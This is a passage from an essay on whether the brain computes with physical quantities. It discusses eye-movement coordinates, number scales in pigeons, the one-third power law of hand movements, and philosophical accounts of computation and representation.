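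Zero is straight ahead, where the horizontal plane meets the plane that divides the body into left and right halves. Angles are positive to the right and upwards, and negative to the left and downwards. An external clock pulses at regular intervals, and a movement's duration is the number of pulses that pass during it. Dividing the change in angle by the duration gives the speed. The record shows how far the eye had turned at each pulse, but not how much effort or energy went into each part of the movement.

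A saccade, a fast eye movement that brings the gaze onto a target, might turn the eye 10 degrees right and 10 degrees up. Researchers could also correctly describe this as a movement of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 degrees, at 45 degrees above the horizontal. If they tilted their axes by 45 degrees, the movement would be about 14 degrees along one axis and 0 along the other. If they instead put zero 5 degrees further left, the horizontal angle would go from 5 to 15 degrees rather than from 0 to 10. The size of the movement is the same in all these descriptions, but its division into two equal parts depends on the researchers' choice of coordinates.

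An axis can also have a basis in the body. The lateral and medial rectus muscles, on either side of the eyeball, turn it horizontally. When the nerve to the lateral rectus fails, people have trouble turning that eye outwards but can still look up and down. A doctor could describe this using tilted axes, but would need a complicated rule for which combinations of the two angles the patient can no longer reach. The damage gives a reason to choose the horizontal axis, although either pair of axes would work for recording healthy movements.

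The choice of what to record can matter more than the choice of axes. Goffart notes that the force in the muscles starts to decline before a saccade ends, and earlier in larger saccades. Records of muscle tension and eye position during the same saccade therefore have different time courses, and changing the units would not turn one into the other.

### Conventional units and real quantities

Goffart concludes that a movement, as researchers describe it, is "the ultimate product of a measurement". Many processes run in parallel in the brain and converge on the muscles, and the recording reduces their combined result to a few curves. The concepts of mechanics describe those curves efficiently, but this doesn't imply that the brain uses the same concepts.

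He also relies on a 1982 argument by András Pellionisz and Rodolfo Llinás. They claimed that separate coordinates for space and time are useless for describing the brain's inner workings, because nothing in the nervous system establishes simultaneity as light does outside it. Light from all parts of a room reaches an observer at almost the same moment, so the observer can say where everything is at that moment. But spikes travel at different speeds in different neurons. Over 10 centimetres, a spike takes 2 milliseconds at 50 metres per second and 100 milliseconds at 1 metre per second, which is longer than many saccades last. The activity contributing to one saccade is therefore spread over much more time in the brain's central regions than in the neurons that drive the muscles.

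Neural delays are a good reason not to expect the brain's activity at each instant to match the recording at the same instant, but a weaker reason to doubt that anything in the brain stands for position or speed. A car's cruise control computes with speed even though it receives its speed signal slightly late. Delays that differ between neurons make the task harder, but later steps can allow for them if they are fairly constant.

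A quantity can also be real even if its unit is conventional. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms up, until it breaks a contact and the heating stops. The thermostat works because the strip responds to temperature. Nothing in the strip is in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and repainting the dial would not change when the contact breaks. A brain could likewise respond to the angle between the gaze and a target without having any degrees, axes or zero point. It would be tracking an invariant, a quantity that stays the same in all the permitted descriptions.

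Poincaré suggested how a creature could detect an invariant without a ruler. When an object moves, the creature can move its eyes to bring the image back to the same place on the retina. A red ball and a grey stone may produce quite different sensations, but if the same eye movement compensates for the motion of both, the creature can treat the two motions as the same change of position. Poincaré thought that a creature that couldn't move would never have acquired the notion of space. He offered no experiment to support this proposal about how the notion might arise, but it shows that sensitivity to position doesn't require the geometer's way of writing positions down.

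So the conventions in Goffart's recordings can't show whether the brain uses the physicist's quantities. His separate argument from recordings of nerve cells bears more directly on whether any of those cells encode eye speed.

### Two inner scales for number

Researchers sometimes disagree about the scale itself. People and animals find it harder to tell 12 from 13 than 2 from 3. In *Numerical Subtraction in the Pigeon*, Brannon, Wusthoff and colleagues describe two explanations. The inner scale for numbers may be logarithmic, so that 12 and 13 are closer together than 2 and 3. Or it may be linear, with numbers evenly spaced but the positions of larger numbers less precise.

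The two explanations predict almost the same mistakes. Suppose that on the linear scale each number has a spread (standard deviation) of 0.15 times its size, a proportion called the Weber fraction. How easily someone can tell 10 from 12 depends on the distance between them divided by their combined spread, which is 2 / (0.15 × √(10² + 12²)), or about 0.85. For 20 and 24, the distance and the spread both double, so the result is the same. On the logarithmic scale, every number has the same spread of 0.15, and the distance between two numbers is the logarithm of their ratio. Both pairs have a ratio of 1.2, so both give ln 1.2 / (0.15 × √2), or about 0.86.

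An observer who picks whichever number seems larger would then be right about 80.3 per cent of the time on the linear scale and 80.5 per cent on the logarithmic one. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take more than 200,000 trials. Even those trials would not show which scale the observer uses, because raising the spread on the logarithmic scale from 0.15 to 0.151 makes the predictions agree. The cognitive neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene (2003) called the psychological predictions of the two models "essentially equivalent". He found it hard to see how behaviour alone could ever separate them, except perhaps with one new method.

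Even successful discrimination experiments therefore leave the question open. In *Visual numerical cognition in pigeons*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained pigeons to match a number they had just seen, and found that, on a linear scale, the birds were more precise with small numbers than with large ones. Both models predict this, but some results fit neither. *The Discrimination and Representation of Relative and Absolute Number*, a thesis on pigeons and humans, reports one set of experiments whose results suggest a linear scale with the same spread for every number, similar to what people show when they count in words.

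The logarithmic scale in psychology began with an assumption about what counts as an equal step. In 1860 Gustav Fechner proposed to measure sensation by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest changes that a person can reliably detect. If each such change is an increase of 15 per cent, it takes about five of them to go from 10 to 20, and about five more to go from 20 to 40, so counting them gives a logarithmic scale. But Luce and Suppes point out that Fechner had no proof that the steps were equal. He needed something like Reichenbach's coordinative definition, because the fact that a person can only just tell 10 from 11.5, and 20 from 23, doesn't show that the two differences feel the same size.

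### Making the animal subtract

John Gibbon and Russell Church looked for a task in which the choice of scale would matter. In their time-left experiment, published in 1981, animals had to compare differences between durations, whereas earlier tasks had only required them to judge which duration was longer.

Suppose one option delivers food 60 seconds after the trial begins, and the other always delivers it 30 seconds after the animal chooses it. The experimenter offers the choice at various times during the first 60 seconds. Early on, the second option is better because it delivers food sooner. Once more than 30 seconds have passed, the first option is better because less than 30 seconds of its wait remain. If the experimenter doubles both waits, to 120 and 60 seconds, the best time to switch preference also doubles, from 30 to 60 seconds.

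An animal that subtracts durations on a linear scale should shift its switching point when both waits double. If it subtracts logarithms instead, the switching point should stay put, because ln 60 − ln 30 and ln 120 − ln 60 both equal ln 2. According to Brannon and colleagues, Gibbon and Church used this reasoning to show that the animals' inner scale for time was linear.

Brannon and colleagues then adapted the task to number, with four pigeons. A pigeon pecked a middle key to produce a certain number of brief flashes of light. It could then choose a standard key, which always delivered food after 4 more flashes, or a "number-left" key, which delivered food after whatever remained of a total of 8. After 3 flashes, 5 remained, so the standard key was better. In other phases the standard and the total were 6 and 12, or 3 and 6. The number of pecks needed for each flash varied unpredictably,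 so the pigeons couldn't rely on the time they had spent pecking. Their choices depended on the number of flashes, and the point at which they switched keys rose and fell in proportion to the standard and the total. Brannon and colleagues concluded that the inner scale for number is linear too.

Dehaene disputed this in a reply in 2001, and two years later he still considered the two models practically equivalent. The design leaves room for doubt because the standard was half of the total in every phase. A pigeon could have done well by switching once it had produced half of the total, without working out how many flashes were left. Half of a number is always the same distance below it on a logarithmic scale (ln 8 − ln 4 = ln 12 − ln 6), so a pigeon using this rule on a logarithmic scale would choose in the same way as one that subtracts on a linear scale. The pigeons also had at least ten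 sessions in each phase, and the analysis used the last five, so they had time to learn a new switching point. Their first few trials in a test with a standard of 4 and a total of 12 would be more informative, because subtraction would put the switching point at 8 and the rule of half would put it at 6.

The experiment therefore tests a scale together with an operation, much as measurements with rods test a geometry together with some physics. Researchers can keep a logarithmic scale if they also change the operation they assume. Unlike in Poincaré's world, the operation is also something in the animal, and researchers can look for it by other means.

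The two scales could also require different numbers of neurons. Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux proposed a network in which neurons detect numbers on a logarithmic scale, and Dehaene argues that this avoids a steep rise in the number of neurons as the range grows. With detectors at intervals of 15 per cent, about 50 would cover the numbers from 1 to 1,000, whereas a linear scale with a detector for every whole number would need 1,000. Dehaene (2007) also presents evidence from response times that learning number symbols may change a person's inner scale from logarithmic to linear. That change could only be a discovery if the scale was a fact about the person rather than a psychologist's choice of how to draw a graph.

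A slide rule shows when the choice of scale stops being a matter of convention. Its marks are spaced logarithmically, so 2 is as far from 1 as 4 is from 2. Evenly spaced marks would work just as well for finding which of two numbers is larger. But to multiply 2 by 3, the user slides one scale along the other, which adds the two lengths, and reads off 6. With evenly spaced marks starting at zero, the same movement would give 5.

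## Can a law of movement hold although nothing computes its terms?

People who draw an ellipse freely slow down at its sharp ends and speed up along its flatter sides. In the 1890s, Alfred Binet and Jules Courtier found that a tight arc takes longer to draw than a shallow arc of the same length. Lacquaniti, Terzuolo and Viviani (1983) expressed this tendency as a formula, in which the hand's speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the path's radius of curvature. This is the radius of the circle that best fits the path at a given point, and it is small where the path bends sharply. The hand therefore moves about twice as fast where the radius is eight times as large.

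Researchers call this relationship the one-third or two-thirds power law, depending on which quantities they measure. If V is the speed, R the radius and k a constant, the law is V = kR^(1/3). Others use the curvature, C = 1/R, and the angular speed, V/R, which is the rate at which the direction of movement turns. Dividing both sides by R gives V/R = kR^(−2/3) = kC^(2/3). The two versions are mathematically equivalent, but *Biological kinematics* (Fraser, Di Luca and Cook, 2025) recommends the one-third version because, in the other, an error in the measured radius affects both sides of the equation and makes the fit look better than it is.

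Similar relationships appear when eyes follow a moving target, when people walk or talk, and when fly larvae crawl, although the exponent for the larvae is closer to a quarter. *What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017) mentions evidence that even imagined movements follow the law. Lacquaniti and colleagues attributed the law to "a built-in tendency of the motor control system". The brain might, for example, estimate how sharply the path bends, take something like a cube root, and set the speed to match. Curvature would then be an internal variable. But the law can also hold without any such calculation.

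### A thrown ball obeys the law

Let x and y be the position of a moving object, x′ and y′ the rates at which they change, and x″ and y″ the rates at which x′ and y′ change. The speed V is √(x′² + y′²). Anything that goes round a bend of radius R at speed V accelerates towards the inside of the bend at V²/R. Now let D be the absolute value of x′y″ − y′x″. This equals the speed multiplied by the sideways acceleration, so D = V × V²/R = V³/R. Rearranging gives

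V = D^(1/3) R^(1/3).

This is an identity that follows from the definitions of speed and radius, so it is true of anything that moves along a smooth curve. It becomes the power law when D stays the same throughout the movement, because D^(1/3) is then the constant k.

A thrown ball satisfies this condition if air resistance is negligible. Its horizontal speed x′ never changes, so x″ is 0, and gravity keeps y″ at −9.8 metres per second squared. D therefore stays at 9.8 times the horizontal speed. If that speed is 10 metres per second, the ball's total speed at the top of its flight is also 10, and the radius there is 10.2 metres. When the total speed reaches 20 on the way down, the radius is 81.6 metres, eight times as large. The ball's speed is thus proportional to the cube root of the radius, although nobody thinks that the ball computes a cube root.

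The law also holds when two sine waves trace an ellipse, one moving the pen from side to side and the other up and down. Suppose x = a cos ωt and y = b sin ωt, where a and b are half the ellipse's length and width, and ω is the angular frequency. Then x′y″ − y′x″ = abω³(sin² ωt + cos² ωt) = abω³, which is constant. If the ellipse is 20 centimetres long and 10 wide, and the pen goes round once a second, it moves at 31 centimetres per second at the sharp ends, where the radius of curvature is 2.5 centimetres, and at 63 centimetres per second at the middle of the flat sides, where the radius is 20 centimetres.

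Springs can produce these sine waves. Gribble and Ostry (1996), in *Origins of the Power Law Relation Between Movement Velocity and Curvature*, simulated a mass attached to two springs at right angles. When they displaced the mass and released it, its movement followed the law, although the simulation contained no controller.

### Is the law an artefact of the arithmetic?

In 2017 the psychologists Richard Marken and Dennis Shaffer claimed that the law is a statistical artefact. Researchers usually test it by plotting the logarithm of speed against the logarithm of the radius and fitting a straight line, whose slope is their estimate of the exponent. But according to the identity, log V = ⅓ log R + ⅓ log D. If researchers leave out D, the slope will be ⅓ + δ/3, where δ is the slope of log D against log R. When D depends little on R, δ is close to zero and the estimated exponent is close to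 ⅓, whatever produced the movement.

Marken and Shaffer also called the law a "behavioral illusion", a term they took from Powers's *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978). They use it for cases in which a relationship between variables seems to reveal the mechanism behind a behaviour but does not. A heated house can produce such an illusion. If the house loses 200 watts for every degree of difference between inside and outside, a thermostat set to 20°C will make the heating supply an average of 2 kilowatts when it is 10°C outside and 4 kilowatts when it is 0°C. Someone who plotted heat against outdoor temperature might attribute the 200 watts per degree to the heating system, although the walls determine it.

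Zago, Lacquaniti and colleagues replied later that year. They agreed that the identity holds for every movement, but argued that the power law can fail because D is not always constant. The orbit of Halley's comet, for example, is a long ellipse whose two ends bend equally sharply, but the comet travels at about 55 kilometres per second at the end near the Sun and 0.9 at the other. A toy train that goes round an elliptical track at a steady speed also breaks the law, with an exponent of zero. Its D rises on the bends by just enough to cancel the effect of the smaller radius.

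Marken and Shaffer (2018), in *The power law as behavioral illusion*, confirmed that planetary orbits break the law, but reported that toy helicopters, thrown Frisbees and footballs follow it well. They pointed out that a regression including D always gives an exponent of exactly a third and fits perfectly, for both living and non-living things. They concluded that the exponent depends on the trajectory and not on how it was produced.

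They supported this with an experiment in which a person used a mouse to move a cursor in an ellipse on a screen. The computer kept adding a slowly varying disturbance to the cursor's position, so the hand had to follow an irregular path to keep the cursor on course. In a typical trial, the cursor's exponent was 0.3, and the fit explained 56 per cent of the variance. The mouse's exponent was 0.05, and the fit explained 1 per cent. (In the two-thirds version, the fit for the mouse appeared to explain 68 per cent, which illustrates why Fraser and colleagues distrust that version.)

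Marken and Shaffer's algebra is correct, and they are right that following the law isn't evidence of a nervous system. But the fit is perfect with D included because the equation is an identity, just as the distance a car covers always equals its average speed multiplied by the time. The fit is therefore not evidence about movement in particular. Their experiment also counts against calling the law an artefact, because the same analysis of the same trial gave very different exponents for the cursor and the mouse. Something made D nearly independent of the radius for the cursor but not for the mouse, and Zago and colleagues were right that the identity can't explain what.

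The experiment does support the narrower claim that the law can hold for the path a person is controlling even when the hand movements that produce it break the law. Nobody could infer the muscle commands from the cursor's speed. Marken and Shaffer also suggest what the person might be controlling. D measures affine velocity, which doesn't change when someone stretches a drawing in one direction and squeezes it in the other so that areas stay the same. In a 1992 experiment by Viviani and Natale Stucchi, people adjusted a moving spot until its speed looked uniform, and they chose motion with an exponent close to a third. So people may try to keep affine velocity, or something like it, looking constant. Researchers could test this by disturbing the candidate quantity to see whether people hold it steady. If they do, the internal variable would be closer to D, which researchers usually leave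 out, than to curvature.

### Noise, filters and springy muscles

Researchers still need to explain why D stays nearly constant when people draw ellipses. The pattern could be a by-product of the body, such as the way muscles stretch and pull, or of some other goal, such as moving smoothly. In either case, the brain would not need to calculate speed from curvature. Before choosing between these explanations, researchers have to make sure that their measurements did not create the pattern.

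Maoz, Portugaly and colleagues, in *Noise and the two-thirds power law*, analysed a series of random points as if a hand had drawn them. They got an exponent of 0.29, and the fit explained 57 per cent of the variance, which researchers in the field would normally accept as agreement with the law. Then they took an ellipse of 35 by 13 centimetres, traced at constant speed, which should have an exponent of zero. Random errors of about 5 millimetres in the recorded positions were enough to make it appear to obey the law. An exponent near a third is easy to get because the slope δ is divided by three, so D has to depend strongly on the radius to move the exponent far from that value. Maoz and colleagues suggested that noise in the motor system itself, and not just in the recording, might be one source of the law, but they did not conclude that the law is bogus.

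Smoothing the data doesn't always solve the problem. Fraser and colleagues cite a demonstration by Stefan Schaal and Dagmar Sternad in which a common type of filter gave a constant-speed ellipse an exponent of a third. The horizontal and vertical movements in a constant-speed ellipse each consist of a basic sine wave and faster ripples. A filter that removes the ripples leaves two sine waves, which obey the law exactly.

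Muscles and limbs can have much the same effect. Gribble and Ostry simulated an arm with two joints, six muscles and a reflex delay of 30 milliseconds. The commands moved the arm's equilibrium position, where the muscles' pulls would balance, around an ellipse at constant speed. The resulting movement showed a relationship between speed and curvature that was absent from the commands, with an exponent that averaged 0.33 across 16 combinations of place, orientation and pace. When the equilibrium position turned back at a sharp end of the ellipse, the springlike muscles pulled against the arm's motion and slowed it.

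A real machine can do this too. In *Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm*, a robot arm followed a target that moved round an ellipse at constant speed. At a slow pace the arm matched the target's constant speed, but at about 0.8 turns per second it could not keep up, and its movement had an exponent of about a third. Fraser and colleagues report that people also follow the law more reliably when they draw ellipses faster, and do not always follow it at a comfortable pace of about one ellipse per second.

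### Moving as smoothly as possible

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it when a driver brakes suddenly. In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that the hand moves in a way that keeps jerk low. Their minimum-jerk model predicts the movement for which the square of the jerk, added up from start to finish, is smallest. If the path and duration are fixed, the model predicts the hand's speed at every point. It is similar in form to the principle of least action, in which a stone's path is found by comparing totals for whole motions.

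Huh and Sejnowski (2015), in *Spectrum of power laws for curved hand movements*, worked out what the model implies for different shapes. They described each shape by ν, the number of times the curvature rises and falls while the direction of movement turns through a full circle. For an ellipse ν is 2, because there are two sharp ends, and for a rounded square it is 4. The predicted exponent is approximately

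β = ⅔ × (1 + ν²/2) / (1 + ν² + ν⁴/15).

For an ellipse this gives 30/91, or 0.33. It rises towards two-thirds for a slowly growing spiral, where ν is close to zero, and falls towards zero for shapes with many corners. The formula has no adjustable numbers that could be tuned to the data. When people drew the shapes on a tablet, their exponents were close to the predictions, as in these examples from one participant:

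| Shape | ν | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral-like curve | 2/33 | 0.665 | 0.664 |
| Ellipse | 2 | 0.330 | 0.355 |
| Rounded triangle | 3 | 0.238 | 0.260 |
| Rounded square | 4 | 0.176 | 0.199 |
| Rounded hexagon | 6 | 0.102 | 0.104 |

When eight people drew spirals, the average exponent was 0.697. Huh and Sejnowski think the one-third law seemed universal because earlier researchers had mostly used ellipses and shapes that behave like them.

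These results are strong evidence that the brain does not set speed by the cube root of the radius. If it did, the exponent would be a third for every shape, and speed would have to be infinite wherever the path is momentarily straight, as in the middle of an S, because the radius there is infinite. The same problems would arise if the brain kept affine velocity constant for all shapes.

The minimum-jerk model is also a formula that fits, which doesn't show that the brain computes jerk. Friedman could have said that the hand moves as if it minimised jerk, just as he said that leaves spread as if they sought the sun. *A computational theory for the production of limb movements* (2021) gets a similar range of exponents from a model that represents a shape as a series of target points, presented at regular intervals. Smooth movement may instead be a side effect of the brain trying to end movements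 accurately despite noise in its commands.

Even so, the brain may need some information about the path's shape to move this smoothly. In Huh and Sejnowski's analysis, the best speed at any point depends on the bends just ahead as well as those just behind, over a turn of about one radian (57 degrees). A passive filter in the muscles can respond only to what has already happened. The two also think muscle filtering is unlikely to produce the different exponents, because it acts over time rather than over angle. So the speed rule may be a by-product of aiming for smoothness even if the brain represents the coming curve in some form.

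### Drawing without sight

Smoothness may not account for every kind of drawing either. Tyler, Mineff and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiomotor dynamics of hand movements during the drawing of memory-guided trajectories*, studied 12 blind people and 4 blindfolded sighted people. After training, participants drew faces and objects from memory in a brain scanner, with 20 seconds for each. For the blind participants' drawings, the one-third law predicted speed less well than simply using the average speed.

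A curve with two regimes fitted better. On the tightest bends, with radii of up to about a centimetre, the exponent was around 1, so the direction of movement turned at a nearly constant rate. On gentler curves the speed levelled off, at 6 to 7 centimetres per second for drawings from memory and 14 to 19 for scribbles. Fitting a single exponent to all the data gave values of only 0.14 to 0.18. The exponent also varies with curvature in walking. *Heterogeneities of the perceptual-motor style during locomotion at height* reports an exponent close to a third for a whole walk, but 0.486 on the sharply curved parts and 0.185 on the gently curved parts.

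The study had no group that could see what it was drawing, so the departures from the law may be due to the complicated pictures or the cramped scanner rather than the lack of sight. Even the better curve explained only 31 to 41 per cent of the variation in speed. But the results show that an exponent near a third can be an average over parts of a movement that follow different rules.

### Is any of it planned?

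Some researchers have tested for the law with the mechanics of the arm held constant. When people "draw" ellipses by pushing against a handle that doesn't move, the forces they produce follow the law. This isn't clear evidence for planning in the brain, because Gribble and Ostry found a similar result when they fixed the hand of their simulated arm in place. Its forces had an exponent of 0.34, although the commands again had no such relationship.

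In *Features of Free Motion Persist in Constrained Actions*, the apparatus forced the hand to move in a circle, so the curvature of its path could not vary, and visual feedback encouraged people to keep a steady speed. The researchers then estimated how the hand would have moved if no forces had acted on it. In the estimated movement, the hand still slowed most where its path curved most. This is better evidence that the brain contributes to the law, although it depends on the estimate being right. Gribble and Ostry themselves accepted that the law might be partly planned, and cited recordings from monkeys' brains in support.

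The explanations may also work together. For ellipses, *Invariances and controlled variables in human arm movement* attributes the law to an interaction between filtering in the sensorimotor system and visual features that the person controls, such as the size of the ellipse. Fraser and colleagues still describe the mechanism as unknown. This uncertainty limits what doctors can learn from recent reports of unusual exponents in autistic people and in people with Parkinson's disease who have not taken their medication. An unusual exponent could reflect a difference in how the brain plans movements or in the muscles and joints, or only how the researchers recorded and smoothed the drawing.

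## What must be true inside a system for it to compute with a quantity?

Springs, filters and thrown balls can all follow the one-third power law without computing any of its terms, so a test for whether a system computes with a quantity must be one that they fail. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that it is not enough for a system's physical states to go through a sequence that matches the steps of a calculation, because a rock would meet that requirement. He had proposed an account of this kind himself in the 1960s.

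### A rock that passes the test

Putnam's argument was about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument using a machine that alternates between states A and B, and a rock observed from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock very slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. If we label all of its states during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A", and the rest "B", the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would.

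The same argument applies to the stepping box that simulates a stone's fall. Anyone could assign the box's stored speeds (0, 0.098, 0.196 and so on) to successive states of a rock on a shelf, and the rock would then "compute" the landing speed. John Searle similarly argued in 1990 that the wall behind him could count as running the word processor WordStar. If Putnam and Searle were right, saying that a brain computes with speed would be true but uninformative, because the same would be true of the wall.

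Chalmers replied that to run a machine, a system must match what the machine would have done in other circumstances as well as what it actually did. If the machine's state C leads to state D, the system must go into D whenever it is in C, even if it never enters C in practice. Labels that someone assigns after watching a rock don't guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, whose successive temperatures someone labels 0, 1, 0, 1. In the evening, the same rock at the same temperature would cool instead. The sun causes each change, so the rock's state doesn't determine what comes next.

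### Why the parts matter

Chalmers then showed that this reply is too weak on its own. A rock would meet the stricter condition for every machine that takes no input if it contained a reliable clock and a "dial", meaning any part that stays in whatever state someone puts it in. Meeting the condition for a machine with inputs is harder, but a system can do so by recording every input it receives. Each history of inputs then leaves the system in a different state, which we can label as the state the machine would have reached after those inputs.

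This has odd consequences. Suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first machine had a dial and a record of its inputs, it would count as running the second machine's computation.

Chalmers therefore also required the match to respect the system's parts. The stepping box stores one number for speed and another for height, and each new height depends on both. Anything that runs the same calculation must have a separate physical part for each number, and a change in one part must affect the others as it does in the calculation. If an engineer raises the stored speed halfway through the simulated fall, the stored height must start to drop faster. An ordinary rock has no pair of parts that work like this. A system that relied only on records would need each part to record the previous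 state of every part. With three parts, it would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps.

Chalmers accepted that such a monster is logically possible and that a better account would exclude it. He also thought the requirement for separate regions might be too strict, since ordinary computers often move a stored number between places in memory.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini suggested a different restriction in 2024, which is that a physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the abstract state it matches. The warming rock fails because we can work out from its temperature how far the sequence has got, which we can't do from a bare "0". Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, praises their book but notes that it has little on how the account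 fits with computational explanation in neuroscience.

These replies seem to answer the objection about rocks and walls. But they only concern whether a system carries out a certain pattern of steps, and the same pattern can serve many purposes. A circuit that repeatedly adds 0.098 to a stored number could be updating a speed or adding 9.8 cents to a bank balance. To say that the circuit computes with speed, we also need a reason to connect its states with speed.

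### Holding the eye at five degrees

The best-understood candidate for such a state in the brain keeps the eye still after a saccade. The eyeball sits in elastic tissue that pulls it back towards the centre. To turn it 5 degrees and keep it there, the muscles have to pull hard for a moment and then keep up a weaker, steady pull. Burst neurons in the brainstem fire intensely during the saccade, specifying the eye's velocity, and then stop, so something has to turn their brief burst into the lasting signal that the steady pull requires.

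The mathematical operation for this is integration, which here means adding up velocity over time. A command of 100 degrees per second that lasts 50 milliseconds adds up to 100 × 0.05 = 5 degrees. A bucket integrates the flow from a tap in the same way: the water level rises while the tap runs and stays where it is afterwards. (Some bacteria integrate too, using chemical reactions.)

The muscles need both the velocity and its integral. Left to itself, an eye drifts back to the centre, quickly at first and then more slowly. It covers about 63 per cent of the distance in a time T, called the time constant. To a good approximation, the signal that produces a given movement is E + T × V, where E is the eye's position and V its velocity. If T is 0.2 seconds and a signal of 1 holds the eye 1 degree from the centre, the signal for this saccade jumps to 20, climbs to 25 as the eye turns, and drops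 to 5 when it arrives. Researchers call this pattern a pulse and a step.

David Robinson, an electrical engineer who studied eye movements, worked out the pulse and step in the 1960s and postulated that the brain contains a neural integrator. According to *Two Electrical Engineers, One Problem, and Evolution Produced the Same Solution* (Dell'Osso, 2021), he inferred the integrator purely from his model, about two decades before there was physiological evidence for it. Around the same time as Robinson's work, another engineer, Leonidas Mantgiaris, independently designed a similar two-part signal to make a chemical mixing plant both fast and accurate.

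Robinson's inference was much safer than inferring from the power law that the brain computes a cube root, because researchers knew something about both the input and output signals. *The Neural Integrators of the Mammalian Saccadic System* (Moschovakis, 1997) describes a second case that leads to the same conclusion. When the head turns, the eyes turn the other way to keep the image steady. The nerve fibres from the inner ear fire in proportion to the head's velocity, but the neurons that drive the eye muscles fire in proportion to the eye's position, so some stage in between has to integrate the velocity signal.

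### What the integrator's state stands for

Suppose the brain does contain a state that rises during the burst and then holds steady. What would make this a computation with eye position rather than just a process that integrates something?

In *Why we view the brain as a computer* (2006), the philosopher Oron Shagrir looks for the answer in a match between the mathematical relations among the brain's signals and those among the things the signals represent. For example, the output of a neural integrator is the integral of its input, just as position is the integral of velocity. Shagrir returned to this idea in *Structural representations and the brain* (2012), which draws on computational work on the eye-movement system.

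But a correspondence like this is easy to find. The water in a bucket could mirror a car's journey if someone turned the tap in step with the accelerator. Shagrir accepts that any physical system, including a stomach or a washing machine, can be viewed as a computer. On his view, scientists choose to treat the brain as a computer because they want to explain how it performs tasks defined by what they represent, such as keeping the gaze on a target. The choice depends on their interests, but they can still discover what the brain represents.

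Maley (2022), in *How (and why) to think that the brain is literally a computer*, aims for a criterion that depends less on perspective: a physical computer manipulates representations using a mechanism sensitive only to the properties that do the representing. In a digital computer, the number 86 might be the pattern 01010110, with 5 volts for each 1 and 0 volts for each 0. In an analog computer, a physical magnitude increases with the magnitude it represents, so 86 might be 86 volts. Changing the voltages in either computer can be part of a computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer can't.

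Maley's example from biology is a moth hunted by bats that locate it by echo. Certain neurons in the moth fire faster as the bat's calls get louder. At low rates the moth steers away, and at high rates it flies erratically or closes its wings. The eye's integrator would also be analog on this account, since many of its cells fire faster the further the eye turns in one direction. A robot eye with a binary number in its memory could hold its gaze just as well, but would be digital. To apply Maley's criterion, we must already be able to recognise a representation. For example, Maley mentions two things the moth's firing rate could stand for, the loudness of the calls and the closeness of the bat.

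The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that such questions need an answer. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises a 2025 book's argument that a computational theory of the brain describes the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the steps it follows, and how nerve tissue carries them out. The theory also includes facts about the normal environment that explain why computing the function is useful there. Saying that a state represents an edge, a distance or a position adds a "gloss", an informal description that suits the theorist's purposes. Egan also applies this to the frog's tectum. A researcher interested in the frog's survival may say that the activity means food, while one who studies how the snap works may say that it means a small dark moving thing.

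On Egan's view, the network really integrates, but "eye position" is part of the gloss. The gloss is useful because it lets us call a drifting eye a mistake. Without it, a damaged integrator just computes something slightly different. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that Egan's realism about the internal states is hard to reconcile with this pragmatism about what they mean.

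In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir objects that the mathematical function may itself depend on what the states represent. His example is an electronic gate with two inputs, whose output voltage is high if at least one input voltage is high. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR. But if low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the same gate computes AND. Depending on how the gate is connected to a robot arm, it could detect pressure on at least one side of the hand or on both sides at once. Nothing in the gate itself determines whether it computes OR or AND. Some philosophers reply that what the voltages mean was never part of the computation, but Shagrir points out that Egan can't say this without making the mathematics a gloss as well.

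This objection is weaker against the integrator than against the gate. Relabelling the signals by swapping left and right, or by doubling every firing rate, would still leave one as the integral of the other, up to a constant factor. Relabelling the position signal by its logarithm would break this relation, but it would also make it harder to describe how the motor neurons use the signal. So which operation the network performs is a fairly solid fact, even if Egan is right that calling its result "position" is partly a matter of convenience.

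### Three conditions

To run experiments, researchers often use working conditions that leave the philosophical question open. Jacqueline Harding proposed three for language models in 2023. For an internal state to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information (as a car's cruise control uses the measured speed), and the state must be able to be wrong. The third condition rules out states that merely register whatever causes them, because a state that represents something must be able to occur when that thing is absent.

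The third condition can also help decide what a state stands for. Suppose a weakened eye muscle turns the eye only 3 degrees, while the integrator settles at the level for 5. The integrator's state is wrong if it stands for the eye's actual position, but right if it stands for the commanded position. To choose between these descriptions, we would have to know how later steps use the signal. Motor neurons use it as a command. If another circuit used it to locate a seen object, that circuit would be off by 2 degrees.

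Not everyone thinks that meeting these conditions is enough. In the 1990s the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor on a steam engine regulates speed without representing it. As the engine turns faster, two weighted arms swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. Van Gelder thought that equations for how the arms and the engine continuously affect each other fully explain this regulation. But the angle of the arms carries information about speed, it sets the valve, and a rusty hinge can make it wrong. The governor therefore computes with speed by the three conditions, much as cruise control does. That seems acceptable, as long as it doesn't imply that the governor thinks.

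Researchers have not yet settled how to use the term "representation". When Luis Favela and Edouard Machery surveyed psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers in 2023, the respondents were unsure which brain activity involves representations and preferred to describe that activity in causal terms.

### What recordings and lesions found

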